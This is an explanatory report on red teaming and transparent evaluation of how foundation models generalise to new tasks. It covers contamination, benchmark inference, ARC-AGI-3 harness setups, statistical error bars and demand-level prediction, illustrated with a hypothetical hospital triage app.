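# Red teaming and transparent assessment of how foundation models generalise to new tasks

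## Foundation models, new tasks and what testing is for

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained once, on broad data, and can then be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind; others handle images, speech or protein sequences. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term in a 2021 Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for many products, all of which can inherit its flaws.

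A developer can adapt a model simply by writing a prompt, which gives the model instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, with each request. A developer can also connect the model to tools, such as a database search. Fine-tuning takes more work and means training the model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A company that builds a product in any of these ways on someone else's model is a downstream developer. If the new use or subject differs from the one the model was assessed for, the developer is repurposing the model, with or without further training.

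A hypothetical hospital wants its app to tell patients how urgent their symptoms are. Patients type in a description, and the app replies with one of four levels: call an ambulance, come in today, see a doctor this week, or stay home and rest. No nurse reads the reply before the patient does. To build this, the hospital licenses a general language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the hospital's own guidelines and fine-tunes it on several thousand old messages that nurses have graded. The model's maker never tested it for this task, but has published its high score on medical exam questions and an account of how testers tried to get harmful answers out of the general chatbot.

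### Why the maker cannot test every use

The hospital's product is one of many that did not exist when the model's maker ran its tests. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and traced large family trees of fine-tuned versions. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. The comparison used the models' descriptions and metadata, so it is only weak evidence of how they behave, but it suggests that testing a parent may not be enough to assess the models fine-tuned from it.

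Developers also cannot list in advance everything a model will be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a description in its prompt, though nobody had specifically trained it to do this or anticipated that it would. Their other example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Its documentation ruled out facial recognition, but CLIP had picked up detailed facial features while learning its general task, so people could repurpose it to recognise faces.

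Models can also change after they are tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, warns that even small changes to an application, including fine-tuning, can alter behaviour unpredictably and may override built-in safety features.

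### The vocabulary of testing

A task is a kind of work, such as grading the urgency of a message. A domain is the subject or setting that the cases come from. Summarising news articles and summarising nurses' notes are the same task in two domains. Generalisation is how well behaviour on tested cases carries over to untested ones. The most common cause of poor generalisation is distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in use. For example, distribution shift occurs when a system trained on one hospital's patients is used at another, even if its code stays the same.

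A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as 500 exam questions with an answer key and one point for each correct answer. A model's score can overstate its ability if the training data contained test items or close copies, a problem called contamination. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs or conditions under which a system fails or does harm. For example, a nurse might describe heart attacks in odd ways to see whether a hospital's system will recommend rest. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the testers judge to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Because the nurse chooses cases to try to make the system fail, this rate does not estimate how often ordinary patients would get bad advice.

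An assessment protocol is the stated plan and record of a test. It covers the claim, the system, the items, the procedure, the scoring, the analysis and the limits. The hospital's protocol might give the software version, specify 600 messages from last winter with two nurses grading each, set the pass mark before the test and note that no message concerned a child. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes a prompt about which populations and settings the test represents badly, and the lack of messages about children would be recorded there.

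### How the practice developed

Written records for models are slightly older than the term "foundation model". In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test conditions, and results for different groups of people. They objected that systematic errors, such as those of commercial face recognition on darker-skinned women, had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. Their two sample cards covered models with a single use each, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. A foundation model has too many uses for such a short list, and by 2021 Bommasani and colleagues had named documentation as one of the things that makes these models hard to evaluate.

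Broad benchmark suites were one response. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), described each use as a scenario, which combines a task, a domain and a language. Before HELM, developers and researchers had tested the average model on 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. The HELM team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96.0%. All the scenarios were in English. The team wrote that no evaluation can consider every scenario and listed the gaps it knew of.

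*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, American military planners had a "red team" play the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams attack its own classified computer systems.

Researchers applied red teaming to language models in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated the process, using one model to write questions for the target model and a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead recruited 324 crowdworkers and published 38,961 of the resulting attacks.

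People adopted the term "red teaming" faster than they agreed on what it covers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six exercises and found that they differed in their purpose, in what they tested and in how much the organisers disclosed. Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red teams attack only the model and neglect the product around it. For the hospital, that would mean neglecting the app, the guidelines and the patients.

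### Three inferences from one result

If a model answers 90% of a set of exam questions correctly, the score describes only how it did on those questions on the day of the test. Anyone who uses the score is inferring something more. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes inferences that people tend to conflate: generalising to more items of the same kind, extrapolating to a different task, and transporting the result to an altered system or a new setting.

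Generalising to similar items is the most modest of these. The evidence for it is a good sample of items that the tester drew by a known rule and kept out of training. Generalisation can still fail when the wording changes slightly, which matters because patients make typos. In HELM, a Microsoft and NVIDIA model's score on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when Liang and colleagues made minor changes to the text, such as adding typos, and counted the worst result among the variants, which is a harsh way to score.

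Predicting how a model will do on a different task takes a different kind of evidence from more exam questions. Reynolds draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations can fit several rules that give different predictions about the next case. A high exam score is equally consistent with a model that reasons well about medicine and one that recognises the patterns of exam questions. These two explanations predict different results only on inputs unlike exam questions, such as a patient's message that says "feeling off since lunch, arm weird" and offers no answer options. To tell them apart, a tester has to sample the new task itself or deliberately vary the suspect feature, for instance by removing the answer options and half the clinical details.

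Two image recognition models with the same benchmark score can perform very differently on new kinds of images. Bommasani and colleagues report that CLIP and a standard network, ResNet50, both reached 76% on ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of photographs. But CLIP was 6% more accurate than ResNet50 on a freshly collected version of the benchmark, and 35% more accurate on sketches of the same kinds of object. CLIP still did badly on satellite images.

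External validity is the question of whether a result still holds for an altered system or in a new setting. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A 2016 evaluation found it highly accurate when compared with the judgment of ophthalmologists. They accept this as good evidence for that one task, but argue that it is still unclear whether the software can guide referrals in a particular clinic, because image quality, patients and missing clinical context differ from place to place. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about trials of AI in use, which is that a single study is informative about one specific configuration.

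Some vendors have already embarrassed themselves by skipping this evidence. Reynolds says that sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented content because the tools searched a trusted database. A later evaluation found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products each invented content on more than 17% of queries. The sellers had inferred how the whole product would behave from a property of one component, without observations to support the inference.

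Good evidence about each step may not show that the whole process works. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that does its own searching. If that product overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include looking for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both original figures are still correct.

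The trouble can persist when the two studies do match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or not) and Z the state of the final work after review. The prediction a buyer wants is then:

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The formula multiplies how often systems with a given score produce each possible state of the draft by how often the final work then turns out a given way, and adds the results. A study of benchmark scores and drafts can supply P(D | B). A study of reviewers typically supplies P(Z | D), an average over all systems, but the formula needs P(Z | D, B), the figure for systems with that particular score. Using P(Z | D) instead is safe only if the score carries no further information about how review will go once the state of the draft is fixed, or if the errors happen to cancel. Reynolds plausibly suggests that this could fail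 because systems with high scores may make more fluent mistakes, which reviewers are more likely to trust.

### What the hospital relies on

Reynolds proposes describing every result by the same five fields, so that mismatches become visible. For the hospital the comparison looks like this:

| Field | The maker's exam result | The hospital's use |
|---|---|---|
| System | The general model | The model plus instructions, guideline search and fine-tuning |
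| Cases | Exam questions that supply every fact needed | Messages from patients, often short and incomplete |
| Conditions | A choice among printed options | Free text in an app, with an immediate reply |
| Outcome | Share of correct options | The right level of urgency, and what the patient then does |
| Period | The version on sale in spring | The version in use next winter, in flu season |

No row matches. If the hospital takes the exam score as its reason to go ahead, it is making all three inferences: that the score would hold on further exam questions, that skill at exams carries over to judging urgency, and that both still hold after the hospital's own changes and with its own patients. The maker's published result provides evidence about the first inference and almost none about the other two. The red-team account has the same limits, because the testers tried to extract harmful material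 from a chatbot, while the hospital's worst case is a polite, helpful-sounding message telling someone with a heart attack to lie down.

The hospital can test its system more directly by freezing it, sampling its own patients' messages and having nurses grade the replies. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local study bypasses the long inference from the exam without confirming it. Such a study could support this use at this hospital for as long as the system and the patients stay much the same, but it would not show whether the model is good at medicine in general.

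## Testing on tasks the model has not seen

Contamination makes a high exam score ambiguous. To find out whether a model's skill carries over to new tasks, a tester needs cases the model cannot answer from memory alone. Testers can make these cases in several ways, but each can lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Making an unseen test

Suppose one question in the maker's medical exam describes a 58-year-old man with crushing chest pain and asks what to do first. The smallest change is to write a twin, a new question with the same topic, format and difficulty, and keep it off the internet. If a model does worse on a set of twins, it may have memorised the originals. But the twins may also be harder, or the gap may be due to chance. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about five points, so a five-point gap is weak evidence. A good way to compare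 the difficulty of the two sets is to give both to people who have seen neither.

A program can quickly make variants of a test question by changing names and numbers. In a medical question, for example, a man in pain might become a 61-year-old woman who has had the pain for forty minutes. A lower score on the variants suggests that the model relied on details that shouldn't matter. Someone still has to check the variants and their answer key, because awkward numbers make arithmetic harder and a new age can change the right answer to a medical question.

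Altering a rule goes further, because it makes the remembered answer wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to add in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, and it did much worse than in base ten. The drop suggests that the skill is partly tied to the usual rule. It could also mean that the model misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple questions to check for that. The hospital could do the same by giving its app a test guideline that differs from the textbooks and checking whether the replies follow the guideline or the textbooks.

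Testers can also use questions that examiners wrote after the model's training data ends. If the model scores lower on these, memory may have inflated its earlier score, but the new questions may also mention drugs it had no chance to learn about. In that case, the lower score would reflect missing knowledge rather than poor transfer. Recent questions may still not be new to the model, because examiners recycle old questions and developers often keep training a model after its first release.

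The most demanding design excludes a whole type of task from the training data. A drop in performance on those tasks suggests that the model needs examples of them before it can do them, although an unfamiliar answer format or having nowhere to keep notes could cause the same drop. Only a developer who controls the training data can apply this design strictly. An outsider testing a commercial model has to invent a task and hope that nothing similar was in the data.

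The absence of a drop is also easy to misread. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the old items and always gets those right, and that it can solve a share p of any other items by itself. It scores c + (1 − c)p on the old test and p on the twins, so:

drop = c × (1 − p)

If a model has memorised half the items on a test and can solve 60% of them without memorisation, it scores 80% on the old test and 60% on matched new items. If it can solve 98% without memorisation, the drop is only one point, even though it has memorised just as much. A strong model that shows no drop can solve the items without having memorised them, but the old test may still have been contaminated.

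### Grade-school mathematics as a test case

The best-known new versions of an existing test are based on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems to match it, for a set called GSM1k. Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families showed signs of having overfitted to the original. The accuracy of the strongest models of the time hardly fell.

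Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant clause, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were rather small, cut scores by up to 65%, because models tended to subtract the five. This is a weakness, but it doesn't clearly show that the models relied on memorised problems, because the added clause also requires them to judge what is relevant, which people sometimes get wrong too.

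These results are now out of date. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. Neither problem had been solved before, so the models could not have memorised a proof. Newer models can therefore do new mathematics, but these proofs do not measure how often the same models fail on an easy problem with odd wording.

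### A contamination audit and its weak points

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looks for contamination in MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It reports three experiments on six models of the GPT-4o generation, which are now old.

They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, including 18.1% of those in science and engineering. The rate was 66.7% in philosophy, but that is only six of nine questions. A question's presence online shows that a model could have trained on it, not that it did. The paper also estimates that contamination added between 3.0 and 5.4 points to accuracy, depending on the category.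 This estimate was calculated by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, rather than by comparing scores on clean and contaminated questions.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other referred to the main subject indirectly, through an associated fact or event. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, a total drop of 7.0 points. In law and ethics, the drop was 19.8 points. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as evidence that models rely on familiar wording. But an indirect reference adds a step, which makes the question harder for anyone, and the paper reports no human check that the rewritten questions kept their answers. There were only about 17 questions per subject area. The averages are also inconsistent, since the same drop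 is 7.0 points when averaged over models and 11.5 when averaged over subject areas.

The third experiment tested whether models could reproduce hidden text. The models were given a question with one wrong option masked, or with one word missing, and had to fill the gap. Including partial matches for the options, the test found a signal of memorisation in 72.5% of the questions. This figure is too high to take at face value, because a fluent reader can guess many missing words from the context. The paper assumes that a model that had not memorised the questions would pick words at random, which gives a baseline of almost zero. Freshly written questions would have given a much better baseline. Models reproduced a masked wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is stronger evidence of memorisation because there is usually little reason to guess the precise wording of a wrong answer.

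DeepSeek-R1's results look faulty. It partly matched 76.6% of the masked options but never reproduced an option or a word exactly, and it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in how the test collected or read the model's replies seems a more likely cause than "distributed memorization", the paper's explanation. Overall, the study provides decent evidence that models had seen parts of MMLU, but poor evidence of how much that raised their scores.

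The drop after rewording could also occur even without contamination, because models answer less consistently on tasks they have only half mastered and become more consistent as they improve. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from six datasets, each in 24 versions with the same meaning. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

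That is mildly good news for the hospital, since a system that is very accurate on patients' messages will probably also handle their typos. But on the easiest dataset, film reviews that the models classified with at least 95% accuracy, they still gave inconsistent answers on 6% to 19% of items. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test closed models or deliberate attacks.

### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

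All these variants stay close to an existing test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tried to build a test with no precedent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

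The designers used no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so that general knowledge would help little. They also had a practical test of novelty. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The score rewards quick learning. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level's score is:

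score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level, and a model that never finishes it scores zero. Later levels count for more.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished all its levels on first sight. At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and scores then rose sharply.

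| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other standard scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the high scores of the later models, but also small models from the same autumn that still score under 6%, so the games have not become easy for all models.

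### The same model with and without its memory

The two columns of the table differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Both setups use the same model weights and the same games.

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap therefore seems to come from losing track, and it would be wrong to attribute the gap to the model having memorised some of the games. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup, where the lowest score came with reasoning switched off.

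OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which setup is right. After GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July, OpenAI reran it with the two memory settings on and tripled its score. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a single setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. It has since begun to publish both figures, which is sensible because they measure different things. The choice of setup can even change the ranking. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup but trailed it in the adapted one.

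A claim that a model "generalises" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people when the software preserves its train of thought, and noticeably less well when it has to rely on its own notes. The hospital should ask which of these setups its app resembles. If a patient writes "chest feels tight" and, ten minutes later, "now sweating too", an app that starts afresh with each message will miss the connection, even if the model did well in tests that preserved its memory.

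Some setups give the model strategies as well as memory. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build software around three of the public games, then tried it on others. With software from a Duke University team, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The strategies people had put into the software suited some games and not others, so the high score was partly due to their work.

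Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general method, in which models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens in the game. They reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights, but anyone can study those games beforehand. The foundation does not count scores on them, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human solutions.

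A system built for the benchmark may still have to learn each game. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, adapted an open model that records confirmed rules and failed guesses in its own files. The system scored 75.56 on a public competition leaderboard, and none of its training used the test games. This is good evidence that it can work out new games, but much weaker evidence about what it would do on other kinds of tasks.

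The games also don't resemble most real work. Their rules never change, each has a definite way to win, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra, and wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question was how robustly it can model new environments.

### Real projects that clients paid for

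The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary work. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. Each consists of the brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. To limit contamination, the team kept 230 of the projects private and checked that none of the briefs could be found by searching.

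An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare that work with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team first tried detailed scoring lists, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still be unprofessional.

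In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An increase this large on private projects is hard to explain by memorised answers.

Novelty is only one of the things that make a task hard, and GPT-6 Astra's two results are hard to explain if generalisation is treated as a single quantity. The model beat the human baseline on almost every level of some thoroughly unfamiliar games, yet about four out of five of its freelance projects were not good enough. The freelance work was more familiar, since the training data surely contained plenty about logos and floor plans, but it required many hours' worth of correct decisions, files that open properly and a result that looks right to a client.

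The 41.3% is also not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client, work whose results take time to appear, and anything their evaluation website could not display. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance site that supplied most of the projects, and those 23 do not include advising patients.

### Once everyone knows the task

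One objection to all such tests is that a novel task stops being novel soon after it is published. In the earlier ARC benchmarks, for example, the official test items were secret but very similar to the public ones. A developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train the model on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this had happened, deliberately or not. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3, given a grid of bare numbers, reasoned about it using the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. This shows that the model was familiar with the type of puzzle, but not that it knew any particular answer.

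The designers responded by hiding more of the test and making the hidden part different. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and mostly use mechanics not found in the public games. Secrecy protects the individual games well, but the genre is known, and since March any company has been able to generate thousands of wordless grid games and train on them. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the jump from under 1% to 70% came from such practice and how much from better general reasoning. The progress on freelance projects and open mathematical problems suggests that general improvement played a substantial part.

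Another response is to keep replacing the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) called ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019, and Faisal reports that a successor about inventing new ideas should appear in early 2027. This works, but evaluations become outdated quickly and scores on successive versions are not comparable. A model's first encounter with a new format is the best evidence of how it handles unfamiliar tasks, and evaluators can collect that evidence only once.

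The objection matters less to someone who needs a model for one particular task. If a developer trains a model on a million invented patient messages and it becomes good at judging urgency, the hospital has no reason to mind that the task is no longer new to the model. The hospital only needs to test the model on real messages it has not seen, and new ones arrive every winter.

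## Predicting success on tasks that were never tested

Even a careful tester covers only a small part of what a model will be used for. People have to predict how it will do on the rest from the results they have. Predictions are safest for new questions of the kind already in the test, but even these are less certain than they appear from a single score.

### From one set of questions to similar ones

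In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that a benchmark score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions from which the benchmark is a sample.

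The best estimate of the two is often the same number, but the error bars for generalised accuracy are wider because there are two sources of chance. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and the people who wrote the test might have picked questions that suited the model better or worse. Only the variation between runs matters for benchmark accuracy. Suppose a test has n questions, the model answers each one k times, and pᵢ is its chance of getting question i right. Then the variance of the average score is:

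for benchmark accuracy: mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n × k)

for generalised accuracy: [variance of pᵢ between questions + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k] / n

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and always gives the same answer to the same question has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But it might score differently on another 100 questions, so the 95% interval for its generalised accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Repeating the test doesn't narrow this interval, because the model will repeat its answers. If a different model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, ten runs of the test narrow the intervals for both its benchmark accuracy and its generalised accuracy to about 2.5 points either way.

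People who compare models often overlook the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. In that case, there is no good evidence that the model that scored higher on the benchmark would also do better on another test.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical method that is common in other fields, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

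log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. The width describes how much difficulty varies between questions. Results also vary within a question when the same model answers it more than once. Assuming a particular shape for the data can give narrower error bars from the same number of answers, but they are trustworthy only if the assumption is roughly right.

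The NIST team tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also estimated how hard each question was for the models. Chemistry was the hardest subject, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. A doctor's sense of which patients are difficult may therefore not reliably predict where the hospital's app will fail.

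Splitting the variation can also reveal differences that an average hides. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data (Penguins in a Table) and one about whether arguments are logically valid (Formal Fallacies). They were more likely to change their answer to the same question on Formal Fallacies, while on Penguins in a Table they found some questions much harder than others. If the hospital's app gives different answers to the same message, running it five times on each message and taking the most common answer might help. This won't help with messages the app reliably misjudges, because it will make the same mistake each time.

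None of this lets the hospital predict from exam questions how well the model will do with patients. The interval for generalised accuracy covers "similar" questions, but benchmark writers rarely draw their questions at random from a defined population. If every question uses the same instructions, a longer test also won't show how much the score depends on their wording.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

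Predicting a model's performance on a new kind of task requires a way to describe what that task has in common with the tasks already tested. The most developed proposal is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026). ADeLe rates each question by what it demands and each model by what it can do, then compares the two.

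There are 18 demand scales. Eleven describe abilities such as understanding text, logical reasoning, working out what other people think, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five describe knowledge of broad fields, with medicine under applied sciences. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and is included partly to account for contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer the question.

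Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with a written description and three example questions for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version that they base each level on how many people one would have to ask to be 95% sure that at least one got the answer right, and that this number grows tenfold with each level. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

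Rating thousands of questions by hand would be very expensive, so the team gave the descriptions to GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and settled on a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with it. GPT-4o therefore applied the scales much as people do, but the scales may still not measure what makes a question hard for an AI, a concern raised by NIST's finding about difficulty labels. Testing this requires checking whether the ratings predict how AIs perform.

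Next, the team ran each model on all the questions and drew 18 curves showing how its success rate falls as each demand rises. For each scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a question whose maths was harder than its reading would not count as evidence about reading. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at level 4.3 right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. A model's 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

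An ability score has an advantage over an average because it doesn't change with the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the testers had included 500 copies of every level-5 question, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

Finally, the team trained a predictor for each model. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability as inputs, but not the question itself, and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. Once the ratings exist, training takes four seconds on a laptop chip.

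### How well the predictions held up

The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question also scores 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between questions.

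Averages have a serious limitation: they can hide poor performance on particular kinds of task. Suppose the hospital's app grades 90% of messages correctly. It might be right on 95% of routine messages, which make up nine tenths of the total, but on only 45% of vague ones. The 90% figure is then an accurate forecast for a month's messages, but it is dangerously optimistic for a vague message such as "feeling off since lunch, arm weird".

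Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others that worked from the text of the questions. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks that they had left out of the training data.

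| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The figures are averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model did. They did better only on questions from new sources, which is the case that matters for repurposing. The predictor based on word embeddings had apparently learned which topics go with success in particular benchmarks, and on new benchmarks it did no better than guessing.

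Predictions based on the demand levels were also much better calibrated, meaning that tasks given a 70% chance of success were solved about 70% of the time. On held-out benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama and 11 for the embeddings.

These results seem to have changed little in peer review. A technical blog post by the ADeLe Team gives the *Nature* version's figures for familiar and held-out tasks, which are nearly the same as the preprint's. For example, GPT-4o's AUROC on held-out tasks is 0.851 instead of 0.852. The average of 0.75 on held-out benchmarks is from the preprint. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, misleadingly says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That number matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not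 the same as accuracy.

The more important problem is that the ADeLe Team tested no models newer than early 2025, and it acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The models it tested ranged from Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. The others included GPT-4o, several Llama 3 models and small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

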